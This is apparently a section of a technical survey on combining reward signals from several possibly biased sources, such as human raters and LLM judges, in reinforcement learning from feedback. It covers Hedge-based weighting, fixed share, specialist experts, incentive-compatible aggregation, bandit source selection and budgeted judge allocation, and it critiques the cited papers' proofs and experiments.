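Epistemic Source Alignment (ESA), which Ghasemi and Crowley proposed in their February 2026 paper on objective decoupling, is Hedge with a fixed rule in place of the trusted answer. Each step runs as follows:

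1. The agent acts, and all the sources score the action.
2. With a fixed probability, 0.1 in the tests, the agent also consults the rule, which returns a value $z_t$.
3. If it consulted the rule, it multiplies each source's weight by $e^{-\eta|y_{t,m}-z_t|}$ and rescales the weights to sum to one. Otherwise the weights stay as they are.
4. It computes a trusted reward, $\hat r_t=\sum_m w_m y_{t,m}$.
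5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains on $\hat r_t$. Q-learning uses it immediately, while PPO stores it until the next batch update.

The agent never trains directly on the rule's value. The rule only shifts trust between sources, which supply the reward wherever the rule does not apply. By the two-world argument, no weighting can be safe without outside information, which the rule provides here.

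The convergence proof assumes that every biased source has a higher expected loss than every truthful one, by a margin of at least $\gamma$. The combined weight of the biased sources relative to the truthful ones then shrinks with the number of checks $n$:

$$\frac{W_{\text{biased}}}{W_{\text{truthful}}}\le\frac{M_{\text{biased}}}{M_{\text{truthful}}}\,e^{-\eta\gamma n}$$

With eight biased sources, two truthful ones, $\eta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.4$, the ratio starts at 4 and falls below 0.01 after 30 checks, or about 300 steps. The size of the majority affects only the starting ratio, so raising it from 80% to 98% would add just 13 checks.

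### What the tests found

In the gridworld with the lava and the worthless candy, averaging the sources' scores gives the candy about +8 and the lava −11. The median follows the biased 80% of sources, giving the candy +10 and the lava −1, which rewards the candy and removes most of the penalty for the lava. Agents trained on either signal failed. Under ESA, a biased source that is off by 49 points at a single check in the lava has its weight multiplied by $e^{-24.5}$, or about 2 in 100 billion, so one check is enough to discount it. The agent has to step into the lava ten times on average before that check happens, which is harmless in a simulation but would not be with a real hazard.

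The second test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward quickly. Eight of the ten sources penalised speed. Averaging them turns a reward of $v$ for speed $v$ into $0.2v-0.8v=-0.6v$, and the standard agent learned to stand still. With ESA the robot reached a speed above 2, about as good as an agent trained on the true reward. However, the paper describes the internal check as a rule about whether effort produces progress, while its table of settings lists the check as the true reward. If the table is right, the agent received the true reward at about 5,000 of its 50,000 steps, and the test shows that ESA works with accurate audits but doesn't show that a partial rule is enough.

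Ghasemi and Crowley varied the share of biased sources in a bandit problem with ten actions, ten sources and 5,000 rounds, repeated twenty times.

| Biased sources | Dawid-Skene | ESA |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Low regret | Slightly higher regret |
| 20% | Low regret | Low regret |
| 40% | Begins to degrade | Near-zero regret |
| 60% | Regret grows linearly | Low regret |
| 80% | No better than averaging | Regret grows more slowly than linearly |
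| 100% | Fails | Fails |

ESA does little harm when every source is honest and keeps working after consensus has failed. Its accuracy fell gradually as noise in the rule grew. Ghasemi and Crowley's explanation of the last row is doubtful. They write that all the weights go to zero and the agent falls back on random actions, a safe default. But the algorithm rescales the weights to sum to one after every check, so they cannot all go to zero. Ten equally biased sources would each keep a weight of one tenth, and the agent would train on the average of their scores.

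Another simulation comes closer to modeling drift. Bias spread through a network of sources like an infection, so sources that began truthful turned bad during the run, and ESA moved its weight to those that remained truthful. This tests whether trust can fall in time, but the simulation, as described, includes no source that recovers and should regain its weight.

### Where the proof stops

ESA's rule has to detect the sources that do the damage, and in the gridworld it does so only because the sources that misreport lava also misreport candy.

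Ghasemi and Crowley also consider sources that adapt to keep their influence. They prove that a source whose bias exceeds $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the average size of the rule's own error, has a higher loss than a truthful source and loses its influence exponentially fast. They conclude that adaptive sources must become effectively truthful, and call the result a truthful equilibrium. But a bias of $2\sigma$ can still reverse a decision. With $\sigma=0.15$, a source may shift each score by 0.3. If the true scores are 0.8 for correcting the user and 0.3 for agreeing, the source can report 0.5 for correcting and 0.6 for agreeing, so agreeing scores higher.

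In practice a smaller bias may also make a source lose weight. If the rule errs equally in both directions, any bias raises a source's average loss, and in the simulation the adaptive sources did cut their bias almost to zero. But these results compare the biased source with a truthful one that makes no errors. A human rater whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 is off by 0.16 on average, while a judge that always scores flattering answers 0.1 too high, with no noise, is off by only 0.1. At $\eta=0.5$, a hundred exact checks on such answers leave the judge with twenty times the rater's weight, even though its bias will persist over many updates and the rater's noise would have cancelled out. Averaging each source's signed errors over a group of similar checks before penalising them would reduce this problem, because it shrinks the noise but not the bias.

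The proof also requires the gap between good and bad sources to stay constant, so that every check moves the weights in the same direction. When a source goes from good to bad, or from bad to good, all the earlier updates work against correcting its weight.

### Slow recovery and fixed share

Suppose source A does worse than source B by 0.4 per check, which at $\eta=0.5$ lowers A's log-weight by 0.2 relative to B's. After 100 checks, A's relative weight is $e^{-20}$, about 2 in a billion. If the two then swap, so that A is accurate and B is off by 0.4, A needs 100 good checks to regain equal weight. If checks happen once every ten steps, the agent follows the wrong source for most of the next 1,000 steps.

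Hedge's guarantee holds throughout. Over the 200 checks, A and B each lose 40 in total, and the learner's loss is within a fraction of a point of that. Static regret is close to zero. Dynamic regret, which compares the learner with whichever source was better at the time, is about 40.

Recovery is even harder if B stays good. If A becomes only as accurate as B, their losses are equal, so their relative weight doesn't change and A stays at 2 in a billion until B fails. A program that stores the weights as double-precision numbers would also round A's weight to zero after about 3,700 bad checks, and good checks could not raise it again.

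Herbster and Warmuth's fixed-share algorithm prevents weights from sinking so low. After each Hedge update, with the weights rescaled to sum to one, every source gives up a fraction $\alpha$ of its weight, and all the sources divide the proceeds equally:

$$w_m\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,w_m+\frac{\alpha}{M}$$

With five sources and $\alpha=0.01$, no weight can fall below 0.002. If A starts at that floor and B holds the rest, A's weight matches B's after $\ln(0.998/0.002)/0.2\approx31$ checks instead of 100. In practice it takes closer to 20, because with a penalty of 0.2 per check a bad source's weight stays around 1%, above the floor, and the sharing keeps adding to that weight while the source recovers.

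The proof of Hedge's bound carries over with one change. The comparison is now a sequence of sources that switches $S$ times. At each switch, the new source holds at least $\alpha/M$ of the total weight, so a switch adds $\ln(M/\alpha)/\eta$ to the bound. With $\alpha$ close to $S/T$ and the best $\eta$, regret against any such sequence is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac T2\left[(S+1)\ln M+S\ln\frac{eT}{S}\right]}$$

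For five sources and 10,000 checks, the regret bound is about 470 with four switches and 1,900 with a hundred, or 0.05 and 0.19 per check. It bounds dynamic regret only against sequences that switch rarely. It also requires guessing how often the best source changes. An $\alpha$ of 0.01 suits one change per hundred checks.

Giving the bad sources a minimum weight lets some of their bias through. In the gridworld, the biased 80% of sources would together keep 0.8% of the weight, which raises the candy's trusted score from −0.1 to about −0.02. That makes the candy slightly more attractive than an empty square, but its score is still far below the goal's 20 points. If a source could report any number, even a weight of 0.002 would be dangerous, because a score of 10,000 would add 20 points to the trusted reward. The learner should therefore cap the reports before averaging them.

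### Sources that are reliable only on some cases

Neither Hedge nor fixed share uses the context. Suppose the flattering judge is exact on arithmetic and off by an average of 0.5 on politics, while a human rater is off by 0.16 on every topic. If four in five audited cases are arithmetic, the judge's average loss is 0.10, which is lower than the rater's 0.16, so Hedge comes to follow the judge on every topic. The learner's static regret against these two sources is tiny, but its error on politics is about three times the rater's.

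Specialist experts, also called sleeping experts, address this. The learner replaces each source with several specialists, such as "the judge on arithmetic" and "the judge on politics". A specialist is awake only on its own kind of case. In each round, the learner combines the reports of the awake specialists, applies the Hedge penalty to their weights, and rescales those weights so that their total stays the same. The weights of sleeping specialists do not change. The test in the running example already behaves like a specialist because it scores only arithmetic.

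The guarantee applies to each specialist on its own rounds. With $n$ specialists, the learner's regret against one that is awake in $T_s$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{\ln n}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T_s}{8}$$

The proof assigns each sleeping specialist the same loss as the awake specialists as a group, up to the small correction in Hoeffding's lemma, so the rounds when it is asleep cancel from the comparison. In the example, the learner would follow the judge on arithmetic and the rater on politics, and its average loss would be near 0.03 instead of 0.10.

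If topics never overlap, running a separate copy of Hedge on each works as well as using specialists. Specialists are more useful when categories overlap. A long political answer in Spanish can activate the specialists for politics, long answers and Spanish, and weight shifts toward those whose categories best predict the judge's errors. Adding categories raises the regret bound only slightly, because the bound depends on $n$ only through its logarithm.

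A specialist's weight stays the same while it sleeps, however many rounds on other topics pass. This suits context-dependent reliability, because the judge's skill at arithmetic does not fade while users discuss politics. But it is wrong for drift, because a specialist that wakes after a long absence still has its old weight, even though the model may have changed. Like separate counts for each topic, specialists can use only features that the learner can see.

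### Sources that want more weight

People and companies may try to influence the weights a learner gives them. Hao and Duan mention weather forecasters' "wet bias", the habit of exaggerating the chance of rain to gain influence over the final forecast. In their model, each human labeler holds a private belief $q$, the probability that the first of two answers is better, and reports a probability $r$. The platform trains on the weighted average of the reports and later learns the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the first answer was better and 0 if not. Each labeler wants to maximize their total weight over the whole run.

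A poorly chosen weighting rule can reward labelers for lying. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026), an extended version of their 2024 work, gives the example of a platform that assigns weight 1 to reports within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 to those within 0.5, and 0 to the rest. A labeler who believes the outcome will be 1 with probability 0.6, and 0 otherwise, expects a weight of 0.3 from reporting 0.6 honestly but 0.6 from reporting 0.8.

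Their own rule lowers the weight in proportion to the squared error:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t\left(1-\eta\,(r-o)^2\right)$$

By the labeler's own belief, the expected squared error is

$$q(1-r)^2+(1-q)r^2=(r-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The labeler controls only the first term, which is zero when $r=q$, so honesty maximises the expected weight. A labeler who believes the trusted answer is 1 with probability 0.6 expects an error of 0.24 from reporting 0.6, 0.28 from reporting 0.8 and 0.40 from reporting 1. Loss functions that reward honesty in this way are called proper. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) shows that honest reporting is the uniquely best strategy only if the weight update itself is a strictly proper scoring rule. The absolute error that ESA uses does not meet this requirement when the trusted answer is 0 or 1. Under absolute error, the same labeler would expect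 an error of 0.48 from reporting 0.6 and 0.40 from reporting 1.

Hedge fails it even with squared error, because the exponential bends the incentive. The labeler now wants to maximise the expected value of $e^{-\eta(r-o)^2}$, and the best report satisfies

$$\frac{r}{1-r}=\frac{q}{1-q}\,e^{\eta(2r-1)}$$

This moves the best report away from the labeler's belief, towards whichever of 0% or 100% is nearer, unless the belief is exactly 50%. At $\eta=1$, a labeler who believes 80% does best to report 90%. At $\eta=0.036$, the rate given by Hedge's regret bound for five sources and 10,000 rounds, the best report is 80.3%, so the flaw has little effect.

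With honest labelers, a proof like the one for Hedge bounds the regret of Hao and Duan's rule by $3\sqrt{T\ln M/2}$, three times Hedge's bound, or about 270 for five labelers and 10,000 rounds. They contrast it with three common methods whose regret can grow linearly. If one of five labelers is always certain and right and the other four always report 0.5, averaging is off by 0.4 in every round, a squared loss of 0.16, and the median is off by 0.5, a loss of 0.25. For expectation-maximisation, Hao and Duan use a case in which one labeler is always right and the rest are always wrong. The method can side with the majority, for a loss of 1 per round, and it also rewards labelers for agreeing with the majority. The comparison is uneven, because Hao and Duan's rule learns the correct answer to every prompt and the other three methods learn none.

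Their rule inherits Hedge's slow recovery. Hao and Duan prove that a more accurate newcomer overtakes an established labeler after a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of their weights, and they say the same bound applies whenever any labeler becomes more accurate than the leader. The ratio grows exponentially with time, so the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to how long the leader has been ahead, although Hao and Duan describe it as independent of how long the established labeler has been there. A labeler who has trailed by 0.2 per round for 5,000 rounds, and then outperforms the leader by 0.2 per round, needs about 5,000 more rounds to catch up. A labeler who has just joined can catch up sooner if the platform gives it a starting weight near the leader's.

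### The fine-tuning tests

In their 2026 tests, Hao and Duan fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to say whether a radio channel was busy or idle. They used data from real WiFi transmissions, with probability estimates of differing quality in place of labelers. In each of twenty rounds, they trained the model on 20,000 examples and tested it on 5,000 prompts. They compared methods by win rate, the share of prompts that the tuned model gets right and the original gets wrong. Their rule had the highest win rate, followed by the median, and Hedge and expectation-maximisation did worse. This measure leaves out prompts that the original got right and the tuned model got wrong, so it overstates the gain for any method that also introduced new errors.

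In separate simulations with 50 labelers, Hedge's average regret did not fall over time, probably because the simulated labelers misreported by much more than was in their interest. Hedge used the same learning rate as Hao and Duan's rule, which is about 0.08 for 50 labelers and 500 rounds. At that rate, a labeler who believes 80% gains most by reporting 81%. The simulations also averaged the loss over twenty prompts per round, which makes the incentive to exaggerate even smaller. Exaggeration that small could hardly have stopped Hedge from learning.

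Hao and Duan chose radio channels and traffic jams because their outcomes are easy to verify. They show that if the verified outcome is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, a labeler's best report moves by at most $\epsilon$ and average regret rises by up to $2\epsilon$ per round. For example, when one outcome in twenty is wrong, a labeler who believes the probability is 80% would report 77%. These results assume that the mistakes are independent from prompt to prompt. In the 2024 version, which concerns ordinary preference labels, the outcome comes from customers' experience with the trained model, so if customers enjoy flattery, an "honest" labeler is one who accurately predicts that they will.

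### When a labeler wants a larger share

Hao and Duan assume that labelers care about their weights before rescaling. But a labeler's influence is its share of the total weight, which also depends on everyone else's weight. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, had already shown that under the same squared-error update, labelers who want a larger share can gain by misreporting.

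In their example, one labeler thinks an event has a 50% chance and the others all report 0. If the event happens, the others lose weight, so each unit of the first labeler's weight becomes a larger share of the total. The first labeler therefore benefits from reporting more than 50%, which is more accurate if the event happens and less accurate if it doesn't. With five labelers and $\eta=0.3$, the best report is about 55%. With $\eta$ at about 0.012, the rate Hao and Duan recommend for 10,000 rounds, it is 50.2%. Their truthfulness theorem therefore doesn't hold when labelers want a larger share of the total weight, but the incentive to misreport is small over long runs.

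Freeman and colleagues remove it entirely with an update that works on the shares $\pi_m$ directly:

$$\pi_{m,t+1}=\pi_{m,t}\Big(1-\eta\big(\ell_{m,t}-\sum_j\pi_{j,t}\ell_{j,t}\big)\Big)$$

A source gains share if its loss is below the weighted average and loses share if it is above. The shares always sum to one, so there is no rescaling step for a source to exploit, and each source's next share falls linearly with its own loss. If the loss is proper, a source therefore maximizes its expected next share by reporting honestly. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) describes such linear updates as a simple way to guarantee honesty, which standard online-learning updates do not.

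The regret bound is $2\sqrt{T\ln M}$, or about 250 in the running case. If reports were honest, the bound for squared error could be much lower. A learner that averages the reports using Hedge with $\eta=0.5$ has regret of at most $2\ln M$, about 3, however long the run. But at that learning rate, a labeler who believes 80% does best to report 85%, so the fast rate that lowers Hedge's regret bound also rewards exaggeration. On forecasts of 267 American football games, Freeman and colleagues found that their update did about as well as the ordinary squared-error update and worse than Hedge. All the algorithms received the same recorded forecasts, so the test measures how much accuracy the honest update loses but not how much it gains by discouraging lies.

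Under this update, honesty is optimal only for labelers who look one round ahead. Those who plan further can sometimes gain by misreporting, although the gains in Freeman and colleagues' examples were negligible. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) removes this incentive with a lottery. For each past round, the mechanism picks one source at random and gives it a penalty point with probability $\frac12+\frac14\ell$, where $\ell$ is the source's loss in that round. It then follows the source with the fewest points. Because the probability of a point increases linearly with the loss, an honest report is best whichever future round the source cares about.

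| Method | What a labeler can want and still do best by honesty | Regret bound | Five sources, 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | None of the goals below | $\sqrt{T\ln M/2}$ | 90 |
| Hao and Duan | A larger total weight before rescaling | $3\sqrt{T\ln M/2}$ | 269 |
| Freeman and colleagues | A larger share in the next round | $2\sqrt{T\ln M}$ | 254 |
| Komiyama and colleagues | Selection in any future round | Order of $\sqrt{TM}\,\log T$ | Constant not stated |

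Komiyama and colleagues assume that each source regards the rounds as independent and that its beliefs are fixed in advance. Both assumptions are less plausible in assistant training, because the sources' reports in one round change the policy, which changes the answers they score in later rounds.

All of these results also assume that labelers want weight for its own sake. Hao and Duan worry instead that labelers will pull the system towards their own preferences. Someone who wants an assistant to favour one political party values weight only as a way to influence the assistant. That person could report honestly on arithmetic for months to build up a high weight, then use it to push the assistant towards that party. A proper loss lowers a labeler's weight for each lie, but it cannot make the lost weight matter more to the labeler than what the lie achieves.

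## Choosing which source to ask

Hedge and the truthful weighting rules score every source in each audited round. A learner often can't afford to ask them all, because human raters charge for each answer and large judges cost more to run than small ones. If it asks only some of its sources, it learns nothing new about the rest. Its choice of source therefore affects both what it trains on now and how well it can choose later.

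### What a query costs

A query can have three downsides for the learner. It uses money, time or computation. If the learner trains on a wrong answer, its policy gets worse. And if the learner can ask only one source per round, asking a doubtful source means going without a report from a better one.

A query made to check a source is called a probe. The learner can keep a probe's wrong answer from damaging the policy by not training on it. Suppose the flattering judge has a new release and the learner wants to know whether it has improved on politics. The learner can ask the judge to score an audited political answer, compare the score with the audit, and leave the score out of training. The probe still has a price and may displace a better query. If the learner can afford to ask its best source in the same round and train on that report, the probe's only drawback is its price.

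The learner also needs something to check a probed source's answer against. Without an audit or a later outcome, it can only check whether the source agrees with the others. Most of the algorithms below train on the same answers they use to judge the source, so bad answers can also harm training.

### Giving uncertain sources a chance

A year before their particle filter, Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider proposed a selection rule based on interval estimation. For each source $m$, the learner computes the upper end of a confidence interval for the source's accuracy:

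$$U_m=\bar s_m+t\,\frac{\hat\sigma_m}{\sqrt{n_m}}$$

Here $\bar s_m$ is the source's average score, $\hat\sigma_m$ is the standard deviation of its scores, and $n_m$ is the number of scores. The factor $t$ comes from Student's t distribution and is about 2 for a long record. The learner asks every source whose $U_m$ is at least some fraction of the highest. It takes the majority vote of their answers as the label, then gives each source it asked a 1 for agreeing with the vote or a 0 for disagreeing.

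Suppose rater A has been right on 90 of 100 items, rater B on 60 of 100, and a new rater on 8 of 10. Their upper ends are 0.96, 0.70 and 1.10. If the cutoff is 80% of the highest upper end, or 0.88, the learner asks A and the new rater but not B. The new rater may be worse than A, but ten scores are too few to tell.

Tarasov, Delany and Mac Namee suggested in 2012 that a system collecting numerical ratings could use a bandit algorithm to choose raters. Each rater is an arm, meaning one of the options the algorithm chooses between, and choosing a rater yields a higher reward when their answers are closer to the consensus. They found the approach worthwhile as long as every rater is available to rate any item.

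Scoring sources by consensus is riskier when the learner also chooses whom to ask. If biased raters outvote honest ones early, the honest raters' scores can fall below the cutoff, and the learner stops asking them. Only the biased raters then vote, and they agree with each other, so later data doesn't correct the mistake.

### Exp3 and importance weighting

Exp3, a bandit algorithm by Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire, adapts Hedge to partial feedback. It scores sources by their losses, which here come from trusted answers. Each round has four steps:

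1. Give source $m$ the probability $p_m=(1-\beta)\frac{w_m}{\sum_j w_j}+\frac{\beta}{M}$, which mixes its share of the total weight with a small uniform share.
2. Draw one source at random with these probabilities, ask it, and observe its loss $\ell_m$ when the trusted answer arrives.
3. Set its estimated loss to $\hat\ell_m=\ell_m/p_m$, and every other source's to zero.
4. Multiply each weight by $e^{-\eta\hat\ell_m}$.

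Dividing by $p_m$ is called importance weighting. Without it, a source would look accurate just because the learner rarely asked it. Suppose a source loses 0.4 whenever it answers and the learner asks it in 5% of rounds. Its raw losses would average 0.02 per round. With importance weighting, its estimated loss is 8 in one round out of twenty and zero in the others, so the average is the correct 0.4.

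The estimates are right on average but very noisy. In this example their standard deviation is 1.7, although the source's actual loss never varies. This noise makes the regret bound larger. With $\beta=0$ and the best $\eta$, Exp3's expected static regret is at most $\sqrt{2TM\ln M}$, or about 400 for five sources and 10,000 rounds, compared with 90 for Hedge. With a thousand sources, Hedge's bound is 186, but Exp3's is larger than the number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing.

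Those figures apply when the learner gets a trusted answer in every round. If it instead audits a random 5% of rounds and also divides by that probability, the bound for five sources rises to about 1,800.

### One worker per round

Hao and Duan show that Exp3, like Hedge, gives workers a reason to misreport. They propose a version of their truthful rule for a platform that can ask only one worker per round. The platform picks worker $i$ with probability $\theta_i$, the worker's share of the total weight, and trains on that worker's report alone. When it learns the correct answer, it updates only that worker's weight:

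$$\gamma_i\leftarrow\gamma_i\left(1-\frac{\alpha\,\ell_i\,(1-\alpha/\theta_i)}{\theta_i}\right),\qquad w_i=(1-\beta)\gamma_i+\beta$$

The loss $\ell_i$ is the squared error of the report, and $\gamma_i$ starts at 1. Dividing by $\theta_i$ is importance weighting again, and $\beta$ keeps every weight above zero so that the platform never stops asking any worker. For five workers and 10,000 rounds, the recommended $\beta$ is about 0.021 and the recommended $\alpha$ is about 0.002. Hao and Duan state that workers do best by reporting honestly and that regret against the best fixed worker grows no faster than $\sqrt T$.

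In a simulation with five workers, the probability of picking the best one rose to nearly 0.8 after 2,500 rounds. With reports from all five, it passed 0.9 within 500 rounds. In another simulation, with 50 workers, the rule's average regret fell over time but Exp3's did not. The rule also had the highest win rate when GPT-2 was fine-tuned on the WiFi data with limited feedback.

The rule as printed never rescales $\gamma_i$, so $\gamma_i$ only falls. Once every worker's $\gamma_i$ is small compared with $\beta$, the weights are nearly equal and the platform picks workers almost uniformly at random. This flaw could not appear in the five-worker simulation because the best worker's reports were within 0.1 of the correct answer, so its squared error averaged about 0.003 and its $\gamma_i$ stayed close to 1.

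But even a very good worker can have a substantial squared error when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an event happens 80% of the time and the best of five workers always reports 0.8, while the other four report 0.5. The best worker loses 0.16 per round on average and the others 0.25. By the end of a 100,000-round run, the best worker's $\gamma_i$ has fallen to about 0.00002, while $\beta$ is 0.007. The platform then picks the best worker only about a fifth of the time and has an expected regret of 0.072 per round. Longer runs spend a larger share of their rounds in this state, so regret grows linearly and the stated bound fails. Rescaling $\gamma_i$ before adding $\beta$ would prevent this, but it might bring back the incentive to misreport that Freeman and colleagues found among labelers who want a larger share of the total weight.

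### When asking competes with acting

The methods so far ask at least one source in every round. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, study a learner that can also skip the question and act on what it already believes. In their model, the Hidden Utility Bandit, there are items of unknown value, arms that produce items at random, and teachers who know what the items are worth. Each round, the learner does one of two things:

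- It pulls an arm, sees which item comes out, and earns the item's utility without seeing it.
- It asks a teacher which of two randomly chosen items is better, and pays that teacher's fee.

The teachers share one utility function $U$ but differ in how often they make mistakes. Teacher $m$ prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-r_m(U(i)-U(j))}}$$

The number $r_m$ is called the teacher's rationality. A teacher with $r_m=0$ guesses, and one with a high $r_m$ is nearly always right. Mistakes are most common when the two items are close in value.

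Since the learner knows each $r_m$, it can discount an unreliable answer by the right amount, and an answer from a guessing teacher doesn't change its beliefs. For each query, the learner pays a fee and gives up the chance to pull an arm in that round.

A noisy teacher can be more informative than an accurate one. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) explains that an accurate teacher reveals which item is better but not by how much. Suppose item A is better than item B by either 0.5 or 2. A teacher with rationality 50 picks A almost every time in either case. A teacher with rationality 1 picks A 62% of the time if the gap is 0.5 and 88% if it is 2, so the frequency of its mistakes reveals the gap.

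Barnett and colleagues choose the teacher whose next answer should reduce the learner's expected error the most. They simulated 21 teachers with rationalities from 0 to 4 who compared restaurants. The learner estimated the restaurants' values more accurately with this rule than when it always asked the most rational teacher. The rule tended to select accurate teachers at first, when the learner needed to find out which features raised or lowered a restaurant's value, and noisier ones later, when it needed to find out by how much. The rule doesn't account for teachers' fees and considers only the next question.

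### How Active Teacher Selection plans

Active Teacher Selection (ATS) plans further ahead. It treats the Hidden Utility Bandit as a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem in which the learner can't see the state directly.

- The state consists of the items' utilities and each arm's probabilities of producing each item. It never changes.
- The actions are pulling any arm and asking any teacher.
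- The reward is the arm's expected utility, or minus the teacher's fee.
- The observation is the item that came out, or the teacher's preference.

The learner represents its beliefs about the state with weighted particles, as a particle filter does. Before each action, a planner called POMCPOW draws possible states from these beliefs and simulates different sequences of actions. At the end of each simulated sequence, the planner estimates the remaining reward by assuming the learner will keep pulling the arm that looks best at that point. The learner takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and plans again. With enough simulations per step, the choice approaches the optimal one, but Freedman and colleagues have no bound for a limited number of simulations.

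They give bounds on the number of queries needed, but the upper bound can't be right as printed. If the learner needs ten correct answers from a teacher who is right 80% of the time, the formula gives fewer than three queries at 95% confidence.

### What the ATS experiments show

All the experiments with ATS are simulations. In the main one, a system recommends AI conferences to a student and learns from three professors which kinds of paper are relevant. The professors have rationalities of 0, 0.01 and 50. They charge no fee, so the only drawback of asking a question is that the system can't recommend a conference that day. Freedman and colleagues ran each of 20 versions of the task 25 times, for 1,000 steps per run.

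They compared ATS with a naive method that explores at random for 50, 100 or 200 steps, estimates the utilities, and then always recommends the conference that looks best. Both methods usually identified the best conference, but ATS earned more discounted reward (which counts early reward more heavily) and estimated the utilities more accurately. It asked fewer questions at the start and kept asking occasionally throughout the run.

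The naive method was at a disadvantage, though, because it could ask only the second professor. In the paper's example, the most and least relevant kinds of paper are worth 8 and 1. With a rationality of 0.01, the second professor picks the better of these two only 51.7% of the time. It's also hard to learn the size of the gaps from his choices. He picks the better of the two most relevant kinds 50.7% of the time if their values differ by 3, and 50.2% of the time if they differ by 1. Telling these rates apart would take tens of thousands of questions.

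ATS did much worse when it chose only when to ask and a random professor answered, pulling all the arms about equally often and usually failing to find the best conference. This shows that the choice of professor matters when two of the three are nearly guessing. Always asking the third professor might have worked just as well, but Freedman and colleagues did not test that.

In a second simulation, asking a teacher cost money. The arms were two COVID-19 vaccines and no vaccine, and the teachers were three ways of testing for infection. Freedman and colleagues based the tests' accuracy and prices on published figures: a symptom survey cost \$1.20, an antigen test \$42 and a PCR test \$62. ATS identified the better vaccine with few tests. A method that picked arms at random and never tested earned slightly more reward, probably because it paid for no tests, but it didn't identify the better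 vaccine. The reward counts only what happens during the trial, so it leaves out most of the value of identifying the better vaccine.

### What happens if a teacher changes

ATS assumes that each teacher's rationality is known and constant. Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate rationality from how often each teacher prefers the better of the same two items. Over 100 simulations with two teachers, the mean squared error was 0.061, with estimates scaled so that the higher one is 1, which means a typical error of about 0.25. That is small enough to tell an expert from a guesser, but too large to separate two similar teachers.

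The assumption that rationality is fixed is more dangerous. Suppose the professor with rationality 50 starts to guess halfway through. When two kinds of paper differ by 1, the model assigns a probability of about $2\times10^{-22}$ to a wrong answer from this professor, so one wrong answer would almost convince the learner that the worse kind is better. The learner can no longer discount bad answers correctly, so they damage its decisions. It keeps asking questions, but only to learn more about the items, because its model cannot represent a change in a teacher.

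The learner could track drift if its state included each teacher's rationality and allowed that rationality to change. Freedman and colleagues consider adding a fixed but unknown rationality to the state and note that even this makes planning harder. Even without this addition, ATS needs a short list of possible utilities and arm probabilities, so it is far from handling a language model's reward function.

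### Several judges on a budget

Language-model judges can differ greatly in price, and the cheapest may be accurate enough on easy items. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how to divide a fixed budget when several judges can score each answer repeatedly.

Their rule is that the learner should spend all of an item's budget on the judge with the lowest $c\sigma^2$ for that item, where $c$ is the judge's cost per query and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its scores on the item. This minimizes the variance of the average score, because a budget of $b$ buys $b/c$ scores, and their average has variance $c\sigma^2/b$. For example, suppose one judge costs 1 per query and another costs 10, and the expensive judge's scores always have a standard deviation of 0.05, so its $c\sigma^2$ is 0.025. On an easy item, where the cheap judge's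 scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, its $c\sigma^2$ is 0.01, so the learner should choose it. On a hard item, where their standard deviation is 0.3, its $c\sigma^2$ rises to 0.09, and the expensive judge is better.

The learner doesn't know the variances in advance, so it first asks every judge about every item a few times. A few scores can agree by chance, so it adds a safety margin to each estimated standard deviation. It then spends the rest of the budget according to the rule. Lee and colleagues prove that with a large budget, the main part of the error bound is the same as if the variances were known, except for a slightly larger logarithm. In tests on synthetic data and resampled scores from HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers, their method was more accurate than dividing the budget equally.

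This method assumes that every judge is right on average, but the flattering judge is not. If that judge gives the same wrong score to a political answer every time, its scores have zero variance, and the rule may use the whole budget on that judge.

Bias matters more as the budget grows. Suppose a judge costs 1 per score, has a variance of 0.09 and scores an answer 0.1 too high, while an unbiased human costs 50 and has a variance of 0.04. Their values of $c\sigma^2$ are 0.09 and 2, so the rule always picks the judge. With a budget of $b$, the judge's mean squared error is $0.09/b+0.01$ and the human's is $2/b$, so the human is better once the budget exceeds about 190. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that real judges may have residual bias and related errors.

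### When a cheap judge improves

*Beyond Static Bias* (Lu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that has to find the best of several options. The learner can evaluate each option with an expensive source that is right on average, or with a cheap one that starts out biased and improves as the learner uses it.

Their algorithm, TACC, knows an upper limit on the cheap source's average bias after any number of queries. It computes two upper bounds on each option's value. One is the average cheap score plus a margin for noise and the bias limit, and the other is the average expensive score plus a margin for noise. It evaluates the option whose lower bound of the two is highest, and chooses a source in two stages:

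1. While the noise margin on the option's cheap scores is above a threshold, it asks the cheap source.
2. Once the margin is below the threshold, it keeps asking the cheap source only if a few more queries would reduce the bias limit enough to be worthwhile. It caps these extra queries so that together they cost no more than one expensive query. Otherwise, it asks the expensive source.

Suppose the best option is worth 0.80, and another option has an average score of 0.62 from the cheap source, a noise margin of 0.03 and a bias limit of 0.18. These add up to an upper bound of 0.83, so the learner can't yet rule that option out. If more cheap queries lower the bias limit to 0.12 and nothing else changes, the bound falls to 0.77 and the learner can reject the option without an expensive query.

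Lu and colleagues tested TACC on four prompts that ask a language model how two sentences relate. The expensive source compared the model's answer with the reference label and cost 500 times as much as the cheap judge. Regret here is the evaluated option's shortfall in quality multiplied by the price of the query.

| Method | Mean regret over 200 runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| TACC | 4,023 | 247 |
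| TACC without the extra cheap queries | 5,201 | 290 |
| Fixed bias limit | 5,359 | 282 |
| Expensive source only | 5,083 | 287 |

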